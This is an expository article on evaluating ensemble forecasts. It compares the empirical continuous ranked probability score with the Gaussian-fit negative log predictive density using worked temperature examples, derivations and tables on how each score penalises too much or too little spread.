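# Scoring ensemble forecasts: empirical CRPS and the Gaussian-fit negative log predictive density

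## What is an ensemble forecast, and what should its score reward?

An ensemble forecast is a set of numbers, called members, that represent possible values of one uncertain quantity. Suppose a weather service runs its model five times and gets 16, 18, 19, 20 and 22 °C for noon tomorrow, and the thermometer then reads 21 °C. That reading is the outcome, y. A scoring rule takes the members and the outcome and returns a single number for the quality of the forecast. Here, scores are penalties, so lower is better.

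The obvious penalty for a single-number forecast is its distance from the outcome. The mean of the five members is 19 °C, which misses the outcome of 21 °C by 2 °C. An ensemble with all five members at 19 °C would miss by the same amount, but it would give 21 °C no chance, whereas the original ensemble has members on both sides of that temperature. A useful score has to distinguish the two ensembles because they convey very different uncertainty.

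Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, use the temperature at London's Heathrow airport as an example and doubt that anyone can usefully judge one probability forecast in isolation. In practice, people compare average scores over an archive of past forecasts and outcomes. Competing forecasting systems need the same archive because some seasons and places are easier to predict than others, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

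### Where ensembles come from

Most of the vocabulary comes from meteorology. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, runs its medium-range model 51 times, and each run is called a member of the ensemble. One control run starts from the best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and the other 50 start from slightly different states. ECMWF also varies the model slightly from run to run because its equations are approximations too, according to the centre's *Fact sheet*. Its longer-range system has produced 100 such members a day since July 2023. Forecasters use the spread of the members as a measure of confidence. A wide spread means the weather is hard to predict that day, and forecasters trust the runs more when they nearly coincide, according to the Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?*

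Bayesian statisticians instead build ensembles from the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible different values of a model's unknown parameters are given the data. A computer repeatedly draws a parameter value from this distribution and simulates one possible outcome with it. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, put the usual number of draws at a few thousand to a few tens of thousands. Successive draws tend to be similar, so they usually carry less information than the same number of independent draws.

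An ensemble can also pool forecasts from several models or several people. Forecasting tournaments such as Metaculus collect forecasts from large crowds, and if each participant gives one number for the same quantity, those numbers form an ensemble. Unlike randomly varied runs of one model, the members of these ensembles are not interchangeable, because one person or model may be consistently better than another. Scoring doesn't have to account for this difference, because it uses only the forecasts and the outcomes.

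### Distribution functions and densities

An ensemble's members represent a probability distribution, which is commonly written in one of two ways. One is the distribution function F, which gives, for each value x, the probability that the quantity ends up at or below x. Each of the m members has probability 1/m, so F is a step function that rises by 1/m at every member. For the five temperatures, F equals 2/5 at 18.5 °C and jumps to 3/5 at 19 °C.

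The density is the slope of the distribution function, or probability per unit. A normal curve with mean 19 °C and standard deviation 2 °C has a density of about 0.2 per degree at its centre, so the chance of a temperature within half a degree of 19 °C is about 0.2.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives frost a 30% chance on each of a hundred nights, frost should occur on about thirty of them. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast is, so we can measure it before we know the outcome.

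An ensemble's calibration is easy to check. With five members, the outcome can fall in six places: below all of them, in one of the four gaps between them, or above all of them. If the members and the outcome come from the same distribution, then over many days the outcome should land in each place about one time in six. Too many outcomes in the two outer places usually mean the ensemble is too narrow. Too many in the middle mean it is too wide, and a steady increase towards one side suggests bias.

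A forecast can be calibrated and still of little use. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 forecasts. Each time, they drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The "ideal" forecaster knew μ and issued the distribution that the outcome was drawn from. The "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, a normal with mean 0 and variance 2, much as someone might forecast every July day from the historical record for July. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained 90.0% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's contained 90.7%, so the two did about equally well on this test. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide, while the climatological forecaster's were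 4.65.

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, give an example of the opposite fault. The outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and the forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.75 instead of 1. Its 90% interval is 2.47 units wide, a quarter narrower than the correct one. It contains about 78% of outcomes, so outcomes fall outside it more than twice as often as the forecast implies.

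Gneiting and his co-authors propose that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, meaning that the best forecaster is the sharpest of the calibrated ones. By this principle, the ideal forecaster is better than the climatological one, and the forecaster with the standard deviation of 0.75 is excluded for miscalibration, regardless of its width.

The difficulty is how strict the calibration constraint has to be. The same simulation included a forecaster, adapted from an example by Hamill, who picked at random among three faulty forecasts: one centred half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one with a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. The faults almost cancelled, so the 90% intervals caught 89.5% of outcomes and the overall check looked flat, although every forecast was wrong. Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that maximizing sharpness under a sufficiently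 strong form of calibration leads to the ideal forecast, but they also construct forecasters who pass the weaker checks and are sharper than the ideal one. They prove a limited version of the conjecture: if a calibrated forecaster issues the same distribution every time, the variance of that distribution cannot be below the average variance of the true distributions.

### Proper scores

A score has to weigh calibration and sharpness together, and many plausible formulas do this badly. We can check a formula using the expected score, the average penalty a forecast would receive if outcomes came from a given distribution. A score is proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one.

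A score that is not proper can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and the penalty is 1 minus the probability they gave to whatever then happens. If they state a probability q of rain, their expected penalty is 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while claiming to be certain of rain lowers it to 0.30. The table compares this linear penalty with two strictly proper scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability of rain and 1 (rain) or 0 (no rain), and the logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

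| Stated chance of rain (true belief 70%) | Linear penalty | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Only the linear penalty rewards the forecaster for exaggerating. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit the 1950 paper that introduced the Brier score with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

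A score should be proper even when the forecaster is a computer program with nothing to gain from dishonesty. Bröcker and Smith argue that propriety is a matter of consistency, whatever the forecaster's motives. An improper score can rank a wrong forecast above the distribution from which the outcomes came, so a modeller who uses it to choose between systems will tend to choose badly.

One of their examples shows that a natural score for an ensemble, the mean squared distance from its members to the outcome, favours an ensemble with no spread. The expected penalty is the squared difference between the forecast mean and the true mean, plus the variance of the outcomes, plus the variance of the forecast. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 °C, members drawn from the correct distribution receive an average penalty of 4 + 4 = 8, while members that all sit at the correct mean receive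 4.

Scoring only the squared error of the forecast's mean removes this incentive, but it also removes any reason to get the spread right. The true distribution achieves the lowest expected penalty, 4 in the example, so the score is proper. It is not strictly proper, because every other distribution with the same mean achieves the same penalty.

A proper score has its lowest expected value when the forecast matches the true distribution, but propriety doesn't determine how fast the penalty grows on either side. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that a broad class of proper scores can penalize underestimating a parameter of the distribution more than overestimating it, or the reverse. The paper also shows that this asymmetry makes hedging possible when the distribution of outcomes shifts.

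### The density that an ensemble lacks

The logarithmic score extends from rain to temperature if we replace the probability with the density at the outcome. But an ensemble has no density, because its distribution function is a step function that jumps at each member. Taken literally, the five model runs give a temperature of exactly 21 °C a probability of zero, so the logarithmic penalty is infinite. The same would happen with almost any outcome and any finite number of members.

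A logarithmic score for an ensemble therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution between and beyond the members. Leutbecher and Baran (2024), in *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score for forecasts issued as multivariate normal distributions*, explicitly assume a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and covariance. Another option is kernel dressing, which centres a bell curve on each member and averages the curves. In *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting* (2016), the width of the curves comes from past data, and the result can be blended with the climatological distribution. If the model supplies a density for each parameter value, a Bayesian modeller can also average those densities over the draws.

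The method used to turn an ensemble into a density affects the result. Krüger and colleagues compared such methods on simulated draws for which they knew the true distribution. Under the logarithmic score, averaging the model's own densities over 50 draws came closer to the true distribution than kernel dressing did with 20,000, and the kernel results varied widely between runs. Fitting a normal distribution takes little computation and needs only the ensemble's mean and variance. The resulting score ignores every other feature of the ensemble, so it is proper but not strictly proper. If the true distribution is not normal, the fitted density does not converge to it as the number of draws grows.

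Scores that work from the distribution function need no such addition, because the ensemble's step function is already a valid distribution function. The following sections compare one score of this kind with one that needs a density. The empirical CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) works from the distribution function. It takes the average distance from the members to the outcome and subtracts half the average distance between pairs of members. The Gaussian-fit NLPD (negative log predictive density) replaces the ensemble with a normal curve of the same mean and variance and penalises a low density at the outcome.

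In the 10,000-round contest, where the forecasters issued full distributions and no fitting was needed, the CRPS and the logarithmic score gave the same ranking. The ideal forecaster came first, with a CRPS of 0.56 and a logarithmic score of 1.41, followed by Hamill's forecaster with 0.61 and 1.52 and the climatological forecaster with 0.78 and 1.75. Both scores put the ideal forecaster first because they are proper and that forecaster issued the true distribution. Real contests rarely include such a forecaster, and Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

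## How are the two scores computed from the same ensemble?

Suppose five model runs forecast tomorrow's noon temperature as 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C. If the observed temperature is 21 °C, the ensemble has an empirical CRPS of 0.6 °C and a Gaussian-fit NLPD of 1.58 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it is 26 °C, the scores are 5.2 °C and 8.58 nats.

### The CRPS as a squared gap

The CRPS compares two distribution functions, the forecast's F and one for the outcome. The outcome's function is 0 at every value below y and 1 from y upwards, because no uncertainty remains once the thermometer has been read. The score squares the gap between the two functions at each value z and integrates over all values:

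CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Here 1{z ≥ y} stands for the outcome's step, equal to 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise.

For an ensemble, F is constant between neighbouring members, so the integral becomes a sum of rectangles. *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2024), a set of ECMWF training slides, explains this interval-by-interval method, which goes back to a 2000 paper by Hersbach. With an outcome of 21 °C, the example has four one-degree intervals.

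| Interval (°C) | Forecast's F | Outcome's step | Squared gap × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 19 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 19 to 20 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 20 to 21 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 21 to 22 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | 0.60 |

If the outcome is 26 °C, the outcome's step is still 0 between 21 and 22 °C, so that interval contributes 0.64 instead of 0.04. Each of the four degrees from 22 to 26 °C contributes 1, because F is 1 and the step is still 0. The contributions below 22 °C sum to 1.2, so the total is 1.2 + 4 = 5.2.

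Each squared gap is also a Brier score. At 20.5 °C, for example, the ensemble gives a 60% chance that the temperature will be at or below that threshold. The reading of 21 °C is above it, so the Brier score is 0.6² = 0.36. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds, according to *The theory of proper scoring rules* in the documentation for the Python library scoringrules. The true distribution gives the best expected Brier score at every threshold, so it also gives the best expected CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery state that the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

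The CRPS squares the difference between the two distribution functions before integrating. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS*, a 2025 ECMWF memorandum, describes the score as the area between the functions, although its formula includes the square. Without the square, the area in the example is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.4, which is the mean distance from the members to the outcome. A score based on that area would favour an ensemble with no spread, because it is lowest when every member equals the median, as *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information* (Zamo and Naveau, 2017) shows.

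### The CRPS as a difference of distances

The second formula for the CRPS uses distances instead of distribution functions:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E denotes an average over such draws.

The formulas agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the interval between them. The average distance between two random numbers is therefore the probability that a point z lies between them, integrated over all z.

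Take a point z below the outcome. It separates X from y if X falls at or below z, which has probability F(z). It separates X from X′ if one of them falls at or below z and the other falls above it, which has probability 2F(z)(1 − F(z)). Subtracting half the second probability from the first leaves

F − F(1 − F) = F²

For a point z above the outcome, X has to be above z for the point to separate it from y, so the first probability is 1 − F. The subtraction then leaves

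(1 − F) − F(1 − F) = (1 − F)²

These are the squared gaps from the integral, so integrating them over the whole line gives the same score. The argument requires a finite average distance, which every ensemble has.

For an ensemble, averages over the members replace the averages over draws:

CRPS = (1/m) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

With an outcome of 21 °C, the members' distances to it are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1, with an average of 1.4. The second term covers all 25 ordered pairs, including the five that pair a member with itself at distance zero. The 25 distances sum to 40, so their average is 1.6 and half of that is 0.8. The score is 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, as before. With an outcome of 26 °C, the average distance to the outcome is 6 and the spread term is still 0.8, which gives 5.2. (The fair CRPS divides the 40 by 20 instead of 25.)

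A forecaster can't lower the score just by making the ensemble very wide, even though the formula subtracts the spread. The ECMWF memorandum addresses this concern by noting that the CRPS is proper. In the example, moving the members five degrees apart, to 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 °C, raises the spread term from 0.8 to 4. But it also raises the average distance to an outcome of 21 °C from 1.4 to 6.2, so the score rises from 0.6 to 2.2. The CRPS is never negative because it is an integral of squares.

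With only one member, the spread term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. A single forecast of 20 °C would score 1 if the observed temperature was 21 °C, and this score is directly comparable with the ensemble's 0.6.

### Sorting instead of comparing every pair

The double sum becomes slow for large ensembles. ECMWF's 51 members form 1,275 different pairs, but 20,000 draws from a Bayesian model form almost 200 million.

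Sorting the members avoids these comparisons. In increasing order, the i-th member is above i − 1 others and below m − i others. When we sum the distances between all pairs, we therefore add its value i − 1 times and subtract it m − i times, for a net weight of 2i − m − 1. The five members have weights −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the weighted sum is −72 − 38 + 0 + 42 + 88 = 20. Counting each pair in both orders doubles this to the 40 found above.

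Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, a paper on a software package for the R language, use a formula that puts both terms of the score into one sum over the sorted members x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₘ₎:

CRPS = (2/m²) Σᵢ (x₍ᵢ₎ − y) (m · 1{y < x₍ᵢ₎} − i + ½)

For an outcome of 21 °C, the five terms are 1.5, 3, 2.5, 0 and 0.5. Their sum is 7.5, and multiplying by 2/25 gives a CRPS of 0.6 °C. The computation time grows roughly as m log m instead of m², where m is the number of ensemble members, and most of it goes to sorting.

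Software may offer several formulas for the CRPS of an ensemble. Zamo and Naveau compared four from the literature and proved that they give only two results, the empirical CRPS and the fair CRPS. The Python library scoringrules computes the empirical version by default, according to its *Ensemble forecasts*, because it treats the members as the whole forecast, not as a sample from a larger distribution.

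### The Gaussian-fit NLPD

The NLPD calculation starts by reducing the ensemble to two numbers, its mean x̄ and its variance s². The five members have a mean of 20 °C. Their squared deviations from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so the variance is 10/4 = 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.58 °C. A normal curve with this mean and variance has the following density at the outcome:

p(y) = (1 / √(2πs²)) · exp(−(y − x̄)² / (2s²))

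Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

NLPD = ½ ln(2π) + ½ ln s² + (y − x̄)² / (2s²)

*The ensemble-adjusted Ignorance Score for forecasts issued as normal distributions* (Siegert, Ferro and colleagues, 2019) uses this score. The score's first term is a constant, 0.92. The second depends on the width of the ensemble and is 0.46 here. The third compares the error of the mean with that width. It is 1/5 = 0.2 for an outcome of 21 °C and 36/5 = 7.2 for 26 °C, so the totals are 1.58 and 8.58. Leutbecher describes the width term as a measure of sharpness and the error term as a measure of reliability, another word for calibration.

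A difference of d nats between two NLPDs corresponds to a factor of eᵈ in density. The fitted curve has a density of 0.207 per degree at 21 °C and 0.00019 per degree at 26 °C, a ratio of about 1,100, or e⁷, so the scores differ by 7 nats.

Dividing the sum of squared deviations by 5 instead of 4 would make the variance 2 and the NLPD scores 1.52 and 10.27. The function for the logarithmic score of a sample in the R package from Jordan and colleagues uses kernel dressing, so its results generally differ from the Gaussian-fit NLPD.

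The Gaussian-fit NLPD is closely related to the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which takes its name from Dawid and Sebastiani (1999), in *Coherent dispersion criteria for optimal experimental design*. For a forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that score is

DS = (y − μ)² / σ² + 2 ln σ

Since 2 ln σ equals ln σ², substituting the ensemble's mean and variance gives NLPD = ½ DS + ½ ln(2π), where DS is the Dawid–Sebastiani score. For an outcome of 21 °C, DS is 0.4 + 0.92 = 1.32, so the NLPD is 0.66 + 0.92 = 1.58. NLPD and DS always rank forecasts identically because halving a score and adding a constant doesn't change the ranking.

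As Siegert and colleagues point out, this identity means that the NLPD can be read both as the logarithmic score of a fitted normal curve and as a score of the ensemble itself, based on its mean and variance. The second reading does not require the forecast to be normal, because the Dawid–Sebastiani score is proper for any distribution with a finite mean and variance.

### Separating the score from the fit

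The NLPD uses a different penalty from the CRPS, and it scores a Gaussian fitted to the ensemble instead of the members themselves. We can separate the effects of these two differences by calculating the CRPS of the same Gaussian.

For a normal curve, the CRPS integral has an exact solution. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, derive it by repeated integration by parts. With z = (y − μ)/σ, it is

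CRPS = σ [ z (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where φ and Φ are the density and the distribution function of the standard normal curve. For an outcome of 21 °C, z is 0.632, φ(z) is 0.327 and Φ(z) is 0.736. The bracket is 0.299 + 0.653 − 0.564 = 0.388, and multiplying by 1.58 gives 0.61. The table extends the comparison to other outcomes.

| Outcome (°C) | CRPS of the members (°C) | CRPS of the fitted curve (°C) | NLPD of the fitted curve (nats) |
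|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.38 |
| 21 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.58 |
| 22 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 2.18 |
| 24 | 3.20 | 3.11 | 4.58 |
| 26 | 5.20 | 5.11 | 8.58 |
| 30 | 9.20 | 9.11 | 21.38 |

The normal fit changes the CRPS by less than 0.1 °C in every row, so the steep rise in the last column comes from the logarithmic penalty. The change is small because these five members are evenly spaced and symmetrical. Jordan and colleagues warn that one weather-verification package calculated the CRPS of a sample through a Gaussian approximation, which can be misleading if the forecast is far from normal.

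### Linear against quadratic growth

The CRPS of the members rises by 4 between 22 and 26 °C and by 4 again between 26 and 30 °C. Over the same two steps, the NLPD rises by 6.4 and then 12.8.

As the outcome rises, the CRPS increases at a rate equal to the fraction of members below the outcome minus the fraction above it. Between 21 and 22 °C, four members are below and one is above, so each extra degree adds 0.6 °C to the score. Beyond 22 °C, all the members are below, so each extra degree adds 1 °C, which is the maximum rate.

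The NLPD rises at a rate of (y − x̄)/s² nats per degree, which has no upper limit. The rate is 0.4 at 21 °C, 2.4 at 26 °C and 4 at 30 °C. Gneiting, Raftery and their co-authors make the same comparison in terms of z. For large errors, the CRPS grows linearly and the logarithmic score quadratically, which makes the logarithmic score very sensitive to outliers.

The quadratic growth comes from the tails of the normal curve, which fall off as exp(−z²/2). The logarithmic score is local, meaning that it depends only on the density at the outcome and not on how much probability lies nearby. If the density has two peaks, an outcome in the dip between them could score worse than one farther from the mean. A fitted normal curve falls steadily on both sides of a single peak, so for any one ensemble the Gaussian-fit NLPD always increases with the distance between the outcome and the mean.

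The empirical CRPS depends on the position of every member, whereas the NLPD depends only on their mean and variance. Members at 17.76, 20, 20, 20 and 22.24 °C have the same mean and variance as the original five, so their NLPD for an outcome of 21 °C is still 1.58, but their CRPS is 0.78 instead of 0.60. The outcome that gives the lowest score can also differ, because the CRPS is lowest at the ensemble median and the NLPD is lowest at the mean, although both are 20 °C in this example.

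### Units and negative values

The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, so a score of 0.6 for a temperature forecast means 0.6 °C. The NLPD is in nats regardless of the outcome's unit. With base-2 logarithms, 1.58 nats would become 2.28 bits.

Changing the outcome's unit affects both scores. Suppose five forecasts of a river's level are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 decimetres and the observed level is 21 decimetres. The numbers match the temperature example, so the scores do too, but both scores would change if we expressed the same levels in metres or centimetres.

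| Unit | Members | Outcome | CRPS | NLPD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 1.8 to 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.06 m | −0.73 |
| Decimetres | 18 to 22 | 21 | 0.6 dm | 1.58 |
| Centimetres | 180 to 220 | 210 | 6 cm | 3.88 |

The CRPS represents the same physical length in every row. The NLPD increases by ln 10, or about 2.30, each time the numbers become ten times larger, because the same probability is spread over ten times as many units. This shift is the same for every forecast of the quantity, so it doesn't affect the forecasts' ranking or the differences between their NLPDs.

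The value in the first row is negative because the fitted curve has a density of 2.07 per metre at the outcome, and minus the logarithm of a number above 1 is negative. A density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1 because it is a probability per unit. Under the fitted curve, the probability that the level is within half a centimetre of 2.1 m is only about 2%. A normal curve has a density above 1 at its centre whenever its standard deviation is below about 0.4 in the chosen unit.

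Zero therefore has no special meaning for the NLPD, and percentage improvements in it depend on the unit. A drop from 2 to 1 nats looks like a 50% improvement, but if the outcome were measured in a unit ten times smaller, the same drop would be from 4.3 to 3.3, or 23%. Gneiting, Raftery and their co-authors advise looking at absolute changes instead. Percentage improvements in the CRPS do not depend on the unit, because changing the unit multiplies every score by the same factor.

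The sign of a published score may also depend on convention. Waghmare and Ziegel note that Gneiting and Raftery's paper treats higher scores as better, while most later papers treat lower scores as better. Under Gneiting and Raftery's convention, the CRPS in the example would be −0.6.

Scale matters most when we average scores over cases that differ in how predictable they are. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, consider normal forecasts for two outcomes with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. If each forecast has the correct standard deviation but its mean is off by one standard deviation, the expected CRPS rises by 0.027 for the first outcome and by 0.27 for the second, so the error on the less predictable outcome counts ten times as much in the average. The expected logarithmic score rises by 0.5 nats for both.

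Bolin and Wallin argue that this dependence on scale can produce unintuitive rankings. For instance, when a model predicts measurements at irregularly spaced locations, those far from any others have the widest forecasts and dominate the average CRPS. But they give an example where the extra weight is useful. If the forecasts are of disease cases in counties with different populations, a score that removed the effect of scale would give more importance to each person in a small county than to each person in a large one.

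## Which is punished more, too much spread or too little?

For normal forecasts, the CRPS penalises a spread of twice the correct value more than a spread of half the correct value, and the Gaussian-fit NLPD does the reverse. This comparison assumes an ensemble with the right mean and so many members that they reproduce a normal distribution almost exactly. The outcomes are normal with standard deviation τ and the forecast has standard deviation σ, so only the spread ratio r = σ/τ can be wrong. Small ensembles are more complicated, and a later section covers them.

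### The expected scores

When we average over outcomes, both distances in the CRPS formula, from member to outcome and from member to member, become average distances between two independent normal variables with the same mean. Their difference is normal with mean zero, and its variance is the sum of their variances. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s is on average s√(2/π) away from zero, an identity that *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (2026) also uses to find expected scores.

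The difference between a member and an outcome has standard deviation √(σ² + τ²), or τ√(1 + r²). The difference between two members has standard deviation σ√2, so half their average distance is σ/√π. The expected score is therefore

expected CRPS = τ [√(2/π) · √(1 + r²) − r/√π]

The true distribution has r = 1 and scores τ/√π, or 0.564τ. Subtracting this gives the excess score:

excess CRPS = (τ/√π) [√(2(1 + r²)) − r − 1]

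For the NLPD, the average squared distance between the outcome and the forecast mean is τ², so the expected score is ½ ln(2π) + ln σ + τ²/(2σ²). Subtracting its value at σ = τ leaves

excess NLPD = ln r + 1/(2r²) − ½

This formula contains no τ. Its derivation uses only the mean and variance of the outcomes, so it also holds when they are not normal, whereas the CRPS formula requires normal distributions.

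| Spread ratio r | Excess CRPS (multiples of τ) | Excess NLPD (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.117 | 6.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.33 | 0.013 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.92 |

Both scores are best when the forecast and the outcomes have the same standard deviation (r = 1), because both are proper. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 °C, a forecast with a standard deviation of 1 °C has an excess CRPS of 0.09 °C, and one with 4 °C has an excess of 0.18 °C. The order reverses for the NLPD, where the excess is 0.81 nats for the narrow forecast and 0.32 nats for the wide one.

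The scores differ most at the extremes. As the forecast narrows to a single point, its expected CRPS rises to the mean absolute error, 0.798τ, so the excess from too little spread never exceeds 0.234τ. A forecast with 2.83 times the correct spread has the same excess. The NLPD penalty for too little spread has no upper limit, because the average error term, 1/(2r²), keeps growing as r approaches zero. At r = 0.25, the outcome is typically about four forecast standard deviations from the mean, and the error term averages 8 instead of the ½ it averages at the correct spread.

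For very wide forecasts, the excess CRPS grows roughly in proportion to r, while the NLPD grows with the logarithm of r, so each further doubling of the spread adds less than 0.7 nats to the NLPD.

A forecast with half the correct spread gets the same CRPS as one with 1.66 times the correct spread, and the same NLPD as one with 3.55 times the correct spread. Compared with a forecast whose spread is between 1.66 and 3.55 times the correct value, the narrow forecast therefore has a better CRPS but a worse NLPD.

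Near the correct spread (r = 1), both penalties are small, roughly 0.14τ(r − 1)² for the CRPS and (r − 1)² nats for the NLPD. A spread error of 12% in either direction raises the expected CRPS by less than 0.4%. *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (Roberts and Leutbecher, 2024) uses the same CRPS formula, with the typical error of the ensemble mean in place of τ. It also reports a test in which one member of an ECMWF ensemble stood in for the real weather. With only five years of past forecasts for estimating the normal climate, a common way of calculating departures from it distorted the ratio of spread to error by about 12%. Removing the distortion improved the CRPS by less than 0.5%, so a modeller who checks only the CRPS could easily miss a spread error of this size.

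### What counts as an equal error

Comparing half the correct spread with double treats spread errors as ratios. The CRPS result changes if we measure them in degrees. Suppose the correct standard deviation is 2 °C and two forecasts have standard deviations of 1 °C and 3 °C. The excess CRPS is 0.092 °C for the narrow forecast and 0.056 °C for the wide one, so the CRPS now penalises the narrow forecast more. The NLPD penalises the narrow forecast more on either scale. Here its excess NLPD is 0.81 nats, compared with 0.13 nats for the wide forecast.

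A practical advantage of ratios is that half and double the correct spread are wrong by the same factor whether we describe the spread by its standard deviation, its variance or the inverse of its variance. If two standard deviations are too low and too high by the same number of degrees, their variances are not wrong by equal amounts.

Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, write that the CRPS does not distinguish between overconfidence and underconfidence, while the logarithmic and Dawid–Sebastiani scores penalise overconfidence much more severely. They cite work by Machete, who defines equal errors differently. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, takes the difference between the forecast density and the true density and reverses its sign at every point. This does not change the excess CRPS, which is the integral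 of the squared gap between the two distribution functions.

If a normal forecast has half the correct spread, its mirror image in Machete's sense has two humps, each about one τ from the mean, and zero density at the mean, so it is not a wider normal curve. CRPS is neutral between the two forecasts, as both have an excess CRPS of 0.046τ. But a forecaster who misjudges the spread of a normal curve usually produces another normal curve, so the comparison of ratios is more useful for spread errors.

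Machete also shows how the logarithmic score differs when there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 80%. Their excess Brier scores are both 0.01, but their excess logarithmic scores are 0.022 nats for the 60% forecast and 0.028 for the 80% forecast, so the more cautious forecast gets the better logarithmic score.

### Why the CRPS penalises double more than half

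Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani prove that the CRPS result for halved and doubled spread holds in any scale family with a finite mean, not only for normal curves. A scale family is the set of distributions made by multiplying every value of one distribution by positive constants, such as all normal curves with mean zero.

The proof starts from the excess Brier score at a single threshold. If the true probability of being at or below the threshold is G and the forecast says F, the expected Brier score is G(1 − F)² + (1 − G)F², which equals (F − G)² + G(1 − G). The second part does not depend on the forecast, so the excess is (F − G)². Adding up over all thresholds gives

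excess CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz

The answer follows from two properties of this integral. It stays the same if we swap the forecast and the true distribution, and it doubles if we double every value, because the gap between the functions keeps its height but extends over twice the length.

Take outcomes with a standard deviation of 2 °C and a forecast with 4 °C. Trading places gives outcomes with 4 °C and a forecast with 2 °C, and the excess is unchanged. Halving every value then gives outcomes with 2 °C and a forecast with 1 °C, and the excess halves. The forecast that is twice too wide therefore costs exactly twice as much as the one that is half as wide as it should be. In general,

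excess CRPS at r = r × excess CRPS at 1/r

The table agrees with this rule. The excess at r = 4, for example, is 0.469τ, four times the 0.117τ at r = 0.25.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score, and with it the Gaussian-fit NLPD, goes the other way in every scale family with a finite variance. It lacks the first property, because trading places changes the excess, so the proof compares the two errors directly. With the right mean, the NLPD excess at 1/r minus the excess at r is

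(r² − 1/r²)/2 − 2 ln r

This difference is zero at r = 1 and has slope (r² − 1)²/r³, which is positive for r > 1, so the narrow forecast scores worse for every such r. The logarithmic term in the paper's version of the formula is half as large, but the difference is still positive.

Giving some thresholds more weight than others can remove the asymmetry of the CRPS. A weight of 1/|z| at threshold z makes the penalties for half and double the correct spread equal, but the score then penalizes a forecast that is too high differently from one that is too low by the same amount. Buchweitz et al. prove that no weighting avoids both problems. When the spread is correct, the ordinary CRPS and the Gaussian-fit NLPD both penalize errors of the mean of the same size equally in either direction.

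The theorem assumes that the forecast and the outcomes belong to the same scale family, a condition that real forecasts rarely meet. The paper therefore includes a test that uses 30 climate models' simulations of monthly maximum temperature in northern summers from 1950 to 2014. At each of 3,055 points on the globe, the researchers shifted the simulated distribution to match the observed mean, then compared the two distributions. If the simulated spread was *a* times the observed spread, they rescaled it to 1/*a* times the observed spread.

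Making the overdispersed forecasts underdispersed by the same ratio reduced the average excess CRPS of all 30 models, and making the underdispersed forecasts overdispersed reduced the average excess logarithmic score of all 30. The differences in shape were evidently too small to undo either effect. The paper finds the same tendencies in rankings of real forecasters, which a later section discusses.

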